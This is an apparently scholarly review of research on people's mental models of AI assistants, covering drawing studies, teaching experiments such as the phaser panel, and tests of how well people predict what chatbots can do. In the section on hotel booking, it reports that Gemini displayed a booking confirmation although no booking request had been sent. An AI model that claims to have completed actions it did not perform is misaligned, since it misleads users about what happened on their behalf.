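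For *Alexa, What's Inside of You* (2023), Horstmann, Strathmann and colleagues held a workshop that involved members of the public in research, and asked 26 participants to draw how they imagined a voice assistant works. Every drawing had the same outline: the user says something, something happens, and the assistant responds. Thirteen participants also had an idea of how the assistant takes in what they say, for example by recording it. Only six showed anything about how it processes the request, such as looking it up in a database, and five showed how it produces the reply.

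Most of the drawings were blank where a false belief about AI would appear. A blank is hard to interpret because the participant may have no belief about that step, or may have one and not know how to draw it. A microphone is much easier to sketch than the sorting of data. A participant who leaves the middle empty also hasn't made a mechanism error, because they haven't claimed anything false. Kempton's Bill would probably have left it empty too if the interviewer had asked him for a diagram of the thermostat instead of asking what he did when he was cold.

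### Magic, search and prediction

For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 ChatGPT users and one Bing Chat user in July and August 2023. Each participant talked the researchers through at least three of their own chatbot conversations. Participants then drew, on a shared online whiteboard or slide, how they thought the chatbot used what they typed to write its replies and to improve the service. The researchers showed them a reference diagram of how such systems work only after they had finished, so that it could not influence their drawings.

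The researchers found three models of how the chatbot produces a reply:

- Four participants treated it as magic. They drew little more than a message going in and an answer coming out. One of them used chatbots every day, for purposes ranging from therapy to programming, and said "I never thought about that before".
- Eight saw it as a "super searcher" that picks keywords out of the message, looks them up on the internet or in a database, and combines what it finds. One of them expected fixed rules for matching the keywords, and another assumed that human beings helped to produce the answers.
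- Six described what the researchers call a "stochastic parrot", a single trained model that writes the reply word by word with an element of chance, much as in Lin's account.

The researchers list no model of this kind for the remaining participant. Nine of the 19 participants had technical backgrounds, including all six people in the last group. Of the other three, two were in the magic group and one pictured a search. A technical background evidently helped but wasn't enough on its own.

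For most of the eight, the search model was a mechanism error, because ChatGPT at that time generally answered without looking anything up. But the eight included the Bing Chat user, whose chatbot did search the web, like the one in the study by Brachman and colleagues. Researchers who score drawings therefore need a separate reference diagram for each product, redrawn when the product changes, as ChatGPT has since.

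Participants had two models of what happens to their words afterwards. Eight thought the company uses their words to judge whether a reply was satisfactory, so that later replies will resemble the successful ones. Ten thought their words become training data and can affect what the chatbot writes in future.

The first of these views is partly right, given how developers use people's preferences in training, but people are wrong to infer from it that their own words stay out of the results. Language models can memorise pieces of their training data and reproduce them when someone types the right prompt. One woman could not see how a zip code in her message could play any part in a future reply. Only three of the 19 participants raised the risk of this kind of leak before the researchers asked about it. One of the three had typed a classmate's name into a programming tool and watched the tool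 fill in the classmate's school ID.

Participants' beliefs about how ChatGPT produces replies poorly predicted their beliefs about what happens to their data. Three people without technical backgrounds, who thought of ChatGPT as searching for answers or as magic, correctly expected that what they typed might influence its replies to other people. One of the six participants who understood word-by-word prediction thought of her messages only as a sign of whether the answers were good. A researcher who asked her only about the replies would have classed her as well informed.

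Some of these beliefs affected what people did. One woman didn't want to share her ChatGPT account because she thought the model was learning from her personally and that someone else's messages would spoil its training. Another woman also believed in a personal model, because she thought the replies got much better over the course of a conversation. She may well have been right about the replies, but the text of the conversation so far is enough to explain the improvement without any change to the model.

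Zhang and colleagues found in pilot interviews that people with little experience of chatbots had little to say about them, so they mostly selected people who used one at least weekly. This produced better drawings but made the group less typical. If even a daily user had never thought about how chatbots produce replies, many occasional users probably had no model to draw. Asking them for a diagram could lead them to invent one, as Payne's questions about bank cards seem to have done.

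### One hotel, two chatbots

By the time of the study by Wang and colleagues, chatbots could use outside services, such as a travel agency, through add-ons called plugins. The researchers had 21 people aged 18 to 62 go through the hotel booking twice, once with Gemini and once with ChatGPT. Gemini looked for rooms through Google Hotels, which belongs to the same company, an arrangement researchers call first-party. ChatGPT used Expedia, a separate firm, which researchers call a third-party arrangement. About half the participants started with each chatbot, and everyone drew a diagram for both.

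The drawings differed mainly in the role they gave to the chatbot:

| Role of the chatbot | Route of the data | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player: it handles the booking itself, with information from its parent company | User, chatbot, parent company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium: it is a window onto the parent company, which arranges the booking | User, chatbot, parent company, plugin | 4 | 0 |
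| Representation: it and the parent company are the same thing | User, chatbot and company as one, sometimes plugin | 4 | 0 |
| Agent: it deals with the plugin directly | User, chatbot, plugin | 9 | 21 |

Participants pictured Gemini in four different ways but agreed on ChatGPT. They also trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more. Of the 21 participants, 20 had privacy concerns about Gemini and only five had any about ChatGPT. This surprised the researchers, because earlier privacy studies had generally found that people worry less about first-party systems.

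Part of their explanation is that people could see more of what ChatGPT was doing. Participants noticed the Expedia logo, knew the company, and concluded that their request was going there. Gemini also showed a Google Hotels icon, but most people didn't notice it at first, and many thought of Google Hotels as just part of Google. In Norman's terms, the two products had different system images, and the drawings reflect what each one showed.

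Wang and colleagues also think that the simpler and more consistent picture of ChatGPT led to the greater trust, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. Nine participants had the same basic picture of both chatbots, drawing each as an agent, yet eight of them worried about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT. If the picture had produced the trust, they should have been about equally worried about both. Google's reputation probably contributed to this difference. One man refused to give Gemini payment details because of Google's privacy record, and a woman assumed that the company would use her data "to sell us more stuff". ChatGPT sent people to Expedia to finish the booking, and six participants thought it needed no privacy notice because it hadn't asked them for anything sensitive.

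Wang and colleagues consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate. The agent model, the most reassuring one, leaves out the parent company. For ChatGPT that is OpenAI, which runs the service and receives whatever people type into it. All 21 participants left OpenAI out of the route. Some may have meant "ChatGPT" to include the company, as the man who omitted Google did with Gemini. But if they thought only the chatbot and Expedia were involved, they felt safest when they had overlooked the company that receives their data.

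### The booking that never happened

Wang and colleagues controlled the conversations more tightly than they had planned because of problems in three pilot studies. Participants understood the questions, but they kept getting inconsistent responses from both chatbots and sometimes could not complete a booking, partly because they all worded their requests differently. The researchers therefore tested several prompts, kept a set that produced fairly consistent responses, and gave these to every participant in the main study. They also supplied a shared account and a sheet of invented personal details. Participants stopped just before submitting the booking, partly to avoid sending the hotel system many false requests and partly because the chatbots were still unstable at that point. The researchers showed them a screenshot of a successful booking from Gemini so they would know how the process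 would have ended.

Fixed prompts and a fixed ending made the drawings much easier to compare, because a difference between two drawings was more likely to reflect a difference between two people. If one person had received a confirmation and another an error message, and only the first had drawn an arrow to the hotel, nobody could have said whether they held different beliefs or had merely seen different things. The choice was reasonable for Wang and colleagues' purpose, which was to study how people picture the flow of data rather than how they experience making a booking.

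The study's design severely limited what it could show about how the public misunderstands chatbots' abilities. The researchers removed an inconsistency that chatbots really have and that people would have encountered at home. The fixed prompts also hid how participants would have worded the request themselves, and therefore what information they thought a chatbot needed. Participants had little to lose because they were using invented details and somebody else's account.

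The screenshot caused a more serious problem. It came from the researchers' own test, in which Gemini displayed a booking confirmation although, as they verified, no booking request had gone out. The interviewer nevertheless told participants, following a script, that "most of the time, it successfully helps you book a hotel". One participant, a software developer, then said that Gemini "directly books the rooms", whereas ChatGPT provides a link and leaves the user to finish. He was right about ChatGPT. His belief about Gemini was apparently a capability error, but the interviewer's statement had given him good reason to hold it.

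People are likely to misjudge a chatbot that confirms a booking it has not made. The researchers could have shown participants the same screenshot without the assurance and asked whether the hotel was now expecting them. They could also have randomly assigned participants to a successful or an unsuccessful ending, which would have kept the results comparable and restored some of the realism. If failure changes how people picture a chatbot as abruptly as it did for Rapp's participants, the two groups should produce different drawings.

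Zhang and colleagues instead let people bring their own conversations. The woman who believed in a personal model had formed that belief over long exchanges of her own, and it would hardly have come up in a short session with someone else's prompts. But their participants had used different versions of ChatGPT for very different purposes, which may explain some of the disagreement between their drawings.

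### What an arrow leaves out

Drawings are a good way to find out who and what people think is involved. A missing or unexpected box prompts questions an interviewer might otherwise never think to ask, such as whether human staff help to write ChatGPT's answers or whether a hotel request passes through OpenAI. A researcher with a reference diagram, such as the one Zhang and colleagues prepared, can check each box and arrow against it and note the mechanism errors.

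The drawings don't show how well people expect the system to work. An arrow from ChatGPT to Expedia looks the same whether the person who drew it thinks the search will succeed nineteen times in twenty or only one. It also doesn't show which requests they expect to fail, such as a room with step-free access or a stay over New Year. Two people could draw identical diagrams even if one expects far too much of the chatbot and the other far too little.

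In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants revealed their beliefs about chatbots' abilities when they talked about their conversations. All of them were more willing to share information when they thought the chatbot could do something useful with it. One man in his late sixties or early seventies gave ChatGPT his detailed medical results after first checking with the chatbot that it could explain them thoroughly. His diagram, which put him in the magic group, would not have revealed that he was relying on the chatbot's own description of what it could do.

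Researchers could learn more from a drawing by asking people to mark the arrow they think is most likely to fail and to write beside it how many bookings in twenty would go wrong there. To check whether that estimate was too high or too low, the researchers would have to make twenty bookings and count how many went wrong there.

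## Experiments that teach people how a device works

Interviews and drawings record beliefs that people already hold, so they can't show whether a better mental model makes people better at using a device. Kempton's feedback theorists, for instance, may have differed from his valve theorists in many other ways. An experimenter can avoid this problem by teaching a randomly chosen half of the participants how a device works inside, and teaching the other half only which buttons to press. If one half then uses the device better, the difference in teaching is the likely reason.

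### The phaser bank

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) gave 40 people a control panel with a power switch, a three-way selector, two push buttons and four lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Twenty of the participants first read that the panel controlled a phaser bank, a weapon on the Starship Enterprise in the television series *Star Trek*. In this fictional system, power flowed from the ship into an energy booster and then to two accumulators, which stored it. The selector determined which accumulator could send power to the phasers. A diagram showed how each switch, button and light related to these parts. They had to answer every question in a quiz about the system before going on. The other 20 learned nothing about what was behind the panel.

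Both groups then practised the same ten procedures. Two were for normal use, one with each accumulator. The other eight were for breakdowns, when people had to either get the light flashing another way or report that it couldn't be done. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made four of the procedures longer than necessary. For example, if the booster's light stayed off after the power went on, nothing else would work, but people following the procedure still had to set the selector and press a firing button before reporting the fault.

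All 40 participants took a test right after training and another in which they were asked to look for shortcuts. A week later, 37 of them returned for a third test.

| | Studied the diagram | Learned steps only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
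| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

Kieras and Bovair put the typical advantage at about 20%, though it was much larger for shortcuts. People spent an average of 19 minutes learning the diagram but saved less than 13 minutes on the ten procedures, so learning it saved time overall only in later use.

Studying the diagram made people more likely to give up without pressing a firing button, because they wrongly concluded that the device could not work. This mistake accounted for 28% of their errors, compared with 5% in the other group. In the terms used for AI assistants, they made a capability error by expecting too little of the device.

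The people who knew the diagram also ignored it at times. In one breakdown the phasers themselves had failed, and the main accumulator's light was on, so there was no point in trying the secondary accumulator. About 80% of the people who knew the diagram tried it anyway, as did 90% of the others. Apparently they had picked up a rule of thumb from the other breakdowns to always try the secondary accumulator before giving up.

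### Working out what to do

Kieras and Bovair suspected that the diagram helped because people could use it to work out the steps, including any they had forgotten. To check, they gave the panel to ten other students without teaching them any procedures and asked them to think aloud while they worked out how to make the light flash. The five who had studied the diagram needed 7.4 actions on average, close to the minimum of seven for the route they chose. Four of the other five found a route that takes only five actions, but they tried 26 actions on average before finding it.

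The breakdowns produced a similar gap. On their first round, students without the diagram averaged 23.1 actions per breakdown, compared with 9.2 for students who had it. Those without it worked from left to right or tried every combination, and they often pressed buttons that could have no effect, such as the firing button for the accumulator they had not selected. Students with the diagram tended to have sensible reasons even for their mistakes. One tried to fire before switching the power on, to see whether the accumulators still held a charge.

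The panel worked the same way for everyone, but only the students without the diagram suspected a trick. "You guys are changing the rules", one complained. Some decided that the device was random, or that it would never work twice in a row. Regular users of AI assistants may draw similar conclusions from a run of good and bad answers. A user who calls an assistant random is partly right, though, because the choice of each token involves some chance.

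By their final round, the students without the diagram needed no more actions than the others. They had reached the same skill through practice, but with much more effort and frustration.

Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps users only if they can infer from it what to do. The knowledge can be shallow and incomplete as long as it supports that inference. For example, hardly anybody understands the telephone network, and understanding it would not help them make a call, because the steps are few and obvious.

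A follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984), tested the parts of the lesson separately. Some students read about the connections between controls and components with all the *Star Trek* material removed, so that the phaser bank became a "pulser" and no component had a stated purpose. They tried 6.3 actions per situation, the same as students who got both the connections and the story. Another group read about the physics of phasers (antimatter, dilithium crystals and "energon rings") but not about what the switches did. They tried 17.7 actions, and students who had read nothing about the device tried 24.3. The story and the physics had no statistically significant effect. The two groups that hadn't learned the connections had only five students each, so the physics may have helped a little, but far less than knowing which control affected what.

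### Calculators, batteries and mice

For *Mental Models and Problem Solving in Using a Calculator* (1983), Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran taught some students step-by-step sequences for standard calculations and taught others how the calculator's internal stores for numbers worked. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, the two groups did equally well on standard problems, but those who knew about the stores did better on new ones. A researcher who had set only standard problems would have concluded that explaining the stores was useless. Researchers studying AI assistants could make the same mistake if they only ask people to do tasks they already do every day.

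The calculator students learned a more or less literal account of the machine, but people often understand a hidden mechanism by comparing it to something familiar, as Kempton's Bill did with a car's accelerator. In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) asked whether such comparisons affect people's reasoning or only give them words for conclusions they reached another way. They studied electricity, which people tend to picture as either water in pipes or a crowd moving through passages.

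People who picture electric current as flowing water should make different mistakes from people who picture it as a moving crowd. Two batteries connected end to end drive more current through a circuit than one, but two side by side drive no more than one. Water tanks work the same way, because stacking one on another raises the pressure and standing them side by side does not. Resistors hold current back, but two side by side let more through than one. This is harder to see with water, where a resistor corresponds to a narrow stretch of pipe, and two narrow stretches sound like twice the obstruction however they are arranged. Nothing in a crowd behaves much like a battery, but the crowd picture makes resistors easier to understand, since twice as many people can pass through two gates as through one.

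Gentner and Gentner gave these problems to 36 students who knew little physics, then asked how they had pictured the electricity. Seven had consistently thought of a fluid and also understood how water behaves. Eight had consistently thought of moving objects. As predicted, the fluid group did better with batteries than with resistors, and the moving-objects group did better with resistors. With 15 people, the result is on the edge of statistical significance, but it links the comparison a person used to the problems they got wrong, which interviews alone cannot do.

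Teaching people a comparison worked less well. In a second experiment, 18 students read a page that explained electricity in terms of water tanks, water pumps or a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. The mice helped with resistors, as expected. The tanks should have helped with batteries but didn't. Gentner and Gentner found from the students' answers to questions about water that most did not know how tanks behave when stacked or placed side by side, so the comparison could not help them understand batteries. Gentner and Gentner also suspected that one page was too little to make people give up the picture of electricity they already had.

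The typewriter analogy caused similar trouble for people learning to use word processors. Learners who thought of the program as a typewriter had little difficulty with the letter keys but more with the backspace and carriage return keys, which worked differently on a computer. Anyone who explains an AI assistant as "a search engine that writes" or "a keen new colleague" runs both risks. The listener may be wrong about search engines, and the assistant may differ from a colleague in an important way.

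### Systems that learn, and a chatbot with a reputation

Unlike thermostats and calculators, a recommender system adapts to its user. In a 2012 study by Kulesza and colleagues, 62 people used a music recommender over several days, some of them after a short lesson on how it chose songs. People quickly formed fairly accurate models of its reasoning, and those whose models improved most were also more likely to adjust the recommender to their satisfaction. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoyed adjusting the recommender may have both learned more about it and got more out of it. But the result fits Kieras and Bovair's condition, because users could correct the recommender and could use their knowledge of how it chose songs to decide which corrections to make.

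A 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, with 17 participants, looked at what an explanation of a recommender should contain. It distinguished soundness (how truthful the explanation is) from completeness (how much of the system it covers). Completeness seemed to matter more for people's mental models. Very unsound explanations, which oversimplified the system, took more mental effort to use, and people trusted them less. The sample was small and the system much simpler than a current AI assistant, but the distinction is useful. "It predicts the next word" is a sound explanation of a language model but a very incomplete explanation of an assistant, because it covers only the model and not the rest of the product.

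Designers also influence what people expect from a chatbot without explaining how it works. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) described the same chatbot differently to different people, for example as a toddler or an experienced professional. Human operators secretly wrote its replies without knowing which description each user had read, so its performance did not depend on the description. Among 260 participants, those who read a description suggesting low competence rated the chatbot better after using it. In a separate study, descriptions suggesting high competence made more people want to try it. A company that wants new users therefore has a reason to raise expectations, even if those users are later disappointed.

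The experiment predates ChatGPT, and a person typing the replies is an odd stand-in for a language model. Still, it shows that a few words of description can change how people judge identical service. The researchers measured what users thought of the chatbot, not whether they could predict what it would get right, so the experiment doesn't show which description gave people the most accurate expectations.

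### Looking inside a language model

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets people with no formal background in AI experiment on the inside of a language model. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and PatchLens shows the intermediate results as a grid, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the words closest to the model's internal state at that point. A user can drag a cell from one prompt's grid to another's and see what changes. For example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but switches to "Paris" after the user drags in the right cell from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower.

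The researchers recruited people online and randomly assigned them to use PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an older website that shows the components of a small language model. Participants then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. Each session took about an hour. The analysis covers 61 people, most of whom used generative AI several times a week or more.

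The 32 PatchLens users got 7.44 questions right on average, and the 29 Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. The difference could easily be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval running from 2.78 fewer correct answers for PatchLens to 0.34 more. One question referred to the model's "weights", a word the PatchLens lessons never used, so it may have tested vocabulary more than understanding. Both groups did much better than the roughly three correct answers expected from guessing. But nobody took the test beforehand, and every group used a tool, so the study cannot show how much of this people already knew.

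The groups did behave differently. Of the PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one Transformer Explainer user. PatchLens users also rated the session slightly less mentally demanding, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8. Many of their prompts followed a pattern from the lessons. In one lesson, the model is given an unfinished sentence about a favourite colour that the user supposedly mentioned earlier, to show that it has only the prompt to work from. A participant then tried, "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday".

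That participant used a fact about the mechanism to write a request that ought to fail, which meets Kieras and Bovair's condition, even if the lesson had supplied the pattern. The test did not measure this ability. All 13 questions are about what generative AI is or how a model or chatbot works, and none is about which of two requests is more likely to go wrong. Someone could get full marks and be no better at deciding when to rely on an assistant.

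### What "it predicts text" lets a user infer

One question is about a chatbot that cites a court case that doesn't exist. The correct answer is that the model produced the false statement by predicting likely text, the same way it produces true ones. This explanation applies equally to every reply, so it gives a user no reason to expect a mistake in one more than in another. It resembles the physics of phasers in Kieras's experiment, which underlies the whole machine but isn't connected to any of the controls.

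It does support one useful inference, that a fluent and confident reply may be false. But acting on that would mean checking every reply, which people who use an assistant to save time are unlikely to do.

Users can infer much more from knowing what information reaches the model. If the memory feature is off, a new conversation contains nothing from yesterday's, so the user needs to paste in whatever matters. A chatbot without web search can't know that this morning's train is late. If a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model generates new text and doesn't consult a record of the steps it took, so its explanation is a poor way to check the answer. Like the phaser diagram, this knowledge shows what is connected to what, and users can work out from it what to do. It is fairly easy to teach, and PatchLens covers some of it.

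However, many failures aren't caused by missing information. In the earlier example, Daniel's assistant had access to his whole spreadsheet, but he couldn't have learned from a diagram of the system whether it could find the fault. Developers can't reliably work this out from the mechanism either, so they test each new language model on thousands of tasks. For questions like this, knowing that a model predicts text doesn't meet Kieras and Bovair's condition, and more detail about the prediction wouldn't help.

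Even a good inference from how a device works can go out of date. Language models process tokens, not letters, so a user might reasonably expect them to miscount the letters in a word. Earlier models often did, but newer ones count much more accurately, partly because they can spell the word out first or run a short program. A user who learned to expect this error from an older model would now underestimate newer ones, even if they had also learned the correct reason for it.

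Lessons about the mechanism may also make people too cautious in general, as the diagram did for some users of the phaser panel. Lincroft and colleagues summarise three studies of what people do after such teaching, and the results are mixed. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave people a short lesson on how a language model works and its limits. Afterwards, people were no less likely to accept incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT, and they ignored correct ones more often. Clerc and colleagues (2026), however, found that students were better at rewording their requests and judging the answers after a two-hour workshop. Vu and colleagues (2026) found that students checked more after "inoculation" training, which generally means warning people in advance about how they might be misled.

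The lessons differed in both length and content, so the studies don't show which one explains the results. Practice may have contributed, since a two-hour lesson leaves more time for it than a short one. The students who never saw the phaser diagram caught up within three rounds of practice, but they could see after every attempt whether the light had flashed. Someone who practises with a chatbot will learn much less from a wrong answer that looks right, unless a teacher points it out.

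## Tests that ask people to predict what an AI can do

A prediction task tests whether people know which requests an assistant will get wrong, regardless of what they know about how it works. It measures capability error directly because participants don't have to explain anything. Ruth, who thinks staff wrote all the answers, could do very well, while Daniel, who knows how the assistant works, could do badly. Prediction tasks also leave researchers less to interpret. Two researchers might disagree about whether Bill's remarks amount to a valve theory, but they would hardly disagree that a prediction of 90% success is too high when the assistant succeeds 60% of the time. The reference standard is a count of the assistant's successes, which anyone can update by running the same requests on a newer product.

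### Scoring an expectation

Let *b* be the success rate that people expect on a task, and *s* the rate that the AI achieves when researchers test it. The signed capability error is

*e = b − s*

A positive error means that people expect too much, and a negative one that they expect too little. The absolute capability error, *|e|*, keeps the size and drops the direction. For a test with *n* tasks, researchers can average either of them:

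mean signed error = (*e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ*) / *n*

mean absolute error = (*|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|*) / *n*

In a hypothetical study, researchers ask people to predict how well an AI assistant can give the time of the next local bus and find the faulty formula in a long spreadsheet. They then have the assistant attempt each task 20 times.

| Task (invented figures) | Expected success | Success in 20 runs | Signed error | Absolute error |
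|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next bus | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| Faulty formula | 0.40 | 0.95 | −0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.775 | −0.125 | 0.425 |

Anyone who saw only the mean signed error would conclude that people slightly underestimate the assistant, and might advise them to trust it a little more. Following that advice would make them miss more buses. The mean absolute error shows that expectations were far off, but not whether they were too high or too low, so a report also needs the error for each task.

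Success rates measured over twenty runs are quite uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of where the long-run rate might lie given a small sample, goes from 0.39 to 0.78 for the buses and from 0.76 to 0.99 for the spreadsheets. People therefore overestimate the assistant on buses by between 0.12 and 0.51, and underestimate it on spreadsheets by between 0.36 and 0.59. The direction of both errors is fairly certain, but the size of the bus error is not. The interval for the mean signed error goes from about −0.22 to +0.02, so twenty runs are too few to show whether people underestimate the assistant on average. With 100 runs and the same success rate, the interval for the buses would shrink to between 0.50 and 0.69.

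These intervals treat people's expectations as exact and the runs as independent. They also depend on what counts as a run. If the researchers asked about the same bus 20 times, they would learn how consistent the assistant is on that request, but very little about how it handles bus questions in general.

Opposite errors can cancel out between people too. Suppose half the participants were certain that the assistant would get the bus right and the other half gave it a 20% chance. Their average expectation would be 0.60, which matches the measured rate, even though each person was off by 0.40. Researchers can avoid this by calculating each person's absolute error before averaging.

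### Right on average and wrong at both ends

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found a real case of errors that cancel out. They had adults attempt 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to measure how hard each one was for people. They gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023. Another 911 people then tried ten problems each and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with small payments for accurate estimates.

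On average, people expected ChatGPT to get 80% of the problems right, and it got 82%. But they expected it to get about 90% right on the problems that people find easiest and about 65% on the hardest. ChatGPT got roughly 80% right at every level of difficulty, so people overestimated it by about ten points on the easiest problems and underestimated it by about 15 on the hardest.

Dreyfuss and Raux call the cause "human projection," meaning that people assume whatever is hard for a person is also hard for an AI. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. Humans got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each right, so the best policy was to give easy problems to humans and hard ones to the AI.

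For 59 of the participants, the AI had a name and appeared to type out its answers. For the other 58, the researchers called it a "black box" and removed every human-like feature. At the end, 34% of the people who saw the human-like AI chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those who saw the black box. Only 55% of the human-like group settled on the best policy, compared with 73% of the black-box group. A human-like presentation can evidently do harm when people have to work out what a machine is good at, although Kempton's farmer lost nothing by calling the furnace "she".

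*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and keep expecting this after seeing evidence against it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicting GPT-4o's choices relied on their own preferences about as much as people predicting other humans' choices did, although this worked much better for predicting humans.

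### What one answer tells people about the next

Outside an experiment, users try an assistant on a few things, see how it does, and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) set out to measure those guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

They write *b(x | f)* for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that a model *f* will answer question *x* correctly. The person then sees how the model answered a different question, *x′*, and may revise the belief to *b(x | x′, f)*. The rule that leads from the observed answer to the revised belief is the human generalization function. Subtracting the old belief from the new one gives the change:

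*Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)*

For instance, someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may become more confident that it can do elementary arithmetic but learn nothing about whether it knows Japanese literature. *Δ* is then positive for arithmetic and zero for literature.

The researchers collected 18,972 examples from people recruited online, each of whom judged 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for testing language models. MMLU has exam questions in subjects such as law and chemistry, and BIG-Bench Hard has puzzles that language models had done poorly on. The survey did not name a particular model.

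In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs, most people did not change their belief. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to select pairs that were more likely to change people's beliefs, and retrained it as more responses came in. This gave them more belief changes to study, but the share of changed beliefs in their data is therefore a poor guide to how often people change their minds in ordinary use.

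People generalized in fairly regular ways. Vafa and colleagues tested how well several programs could predict which of 492 new question pairs would change people's beliefs. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen pair that changed beliefs above one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. A program that used only whether the model had answered *x′* correctly scored 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. BERT, which was given the text of the questions, scored 0.81. GPT-4, which was given ten examples, scored only 0.64.

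Mistakes changed people's beliefs more than successes did. BERT's predicted chance of a changed belief averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one of the researchers' examples, a correct answer to a simple question about colours would do little to raise people's confidence in a chemistry answer, but a wrong one would be more likely to change it. Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pattern with mathematics problems. Failure on an easy problem lowered expectations more than failure on a hard one, and success on a hard problem raised them more than success on an easy one.

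Vafa and colleagues also asked some respondents for their reasons. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know." Another thought the model had a database of questions it had already answered, which is close to Ruth's theory. A third thought both questions could be answered by searching online and took this as a sign that the model would do badly. So beliefs about the mechanism do affect expectations, though the researchers printed only a few of these comments and did not count them.

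### How a better model can do worse

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but people give different models different ones. Vafa and colleagues express this with two sums. Let *t(x, f(x))* be 1 if model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it does not. On a benchmark where question *x* makes up a share *p(x)* of the test, the model's score is

*Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))*

In use, the share of each question depends on what people think the model can do. Calling that share *h(x | f)*, the score becomes

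*Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))*

A model that can answer everything another model can, and more, can't do worse on the first sum, but it can do worse on the second if its extra successes encourage people to ask it things it can't do.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable. A person who tries the first model soon discovers its limits and uses it only for arithmetic. A person who sees the second do multivariable calculus reasonably concludes that it can also do single-variable calculus.

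Suppose each person has 100 questions of each kind. The first gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones. The second gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If wrong answers do no harm, the second person does better. But if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as it might in a dose calculation, the second person would have been better off with the weaker model.

To see whether real models behave like this, the researchers compared eight of them with people's beliefs, as estimated by BERT, on 500 pairs of questions. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they scored each belief *b* as

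*yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)*

A model scores well if people are confident about the questions it gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. The number *α* sets how much the doubt counts. At *α* = 1, the score suits a person who will use a model that is more likely right than wrong. At *α* = 99, it suits someone who wants to be 99% sure the model is right before using it. The researchers divided by the total weight to keep every score between 0 and 1.

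| Model | Score for a user who needs to be 50% sure | Score for a user who needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the best score of all eight models in the first column and the worst in the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

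The second column is weaker evidence than the ranking suggests. The best and worst models differ by only 0.013, and some of that may come from which 500 pairs the researchers drew. At *α* = 99, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong, which was 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. Because the score is divided by the total weight, it also doesn't reflect that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes. The result supports the claim that people foresee a strong model's mistakes no better than a weak one's, but it doesn't show that people who used GPT-4 would get more wrong answers than people who used Alpaca.

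All eight models are old, and current ones get most of these benchmark questions right. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole survey with newer models. The argument about calculus holds for any model with uneven abilities, but how well people can foresee current models' mistakes is still unknown. Vafa and colleagues also expected the human generalization function to change as people got to know language models better.

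### How far people change their minds

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and predicted before each attempt whether it would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it got right.

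People bid less the more failures they had seen, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although Dreyfuss and Raux's work suggests that failures on simple diagrams should have lowered bids more. Perhaps people project human difficulty onto an AI mainly when they have little other evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw a single success or failure before revising their belief, while Anthis's saw ten attempts in order of difficulty, followed by a summary.

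A bid is also a less direct measure than a stated belief. Someone who cares only about the money should bid 50 cents times the chance of success, so a bid of 27 cents implies a 54% chance. Yet the people who made those bids had seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten. They may have expected too little of it, but they also had to write the instructions themselves, and may have doubted their ability to do that or disliked gambling.

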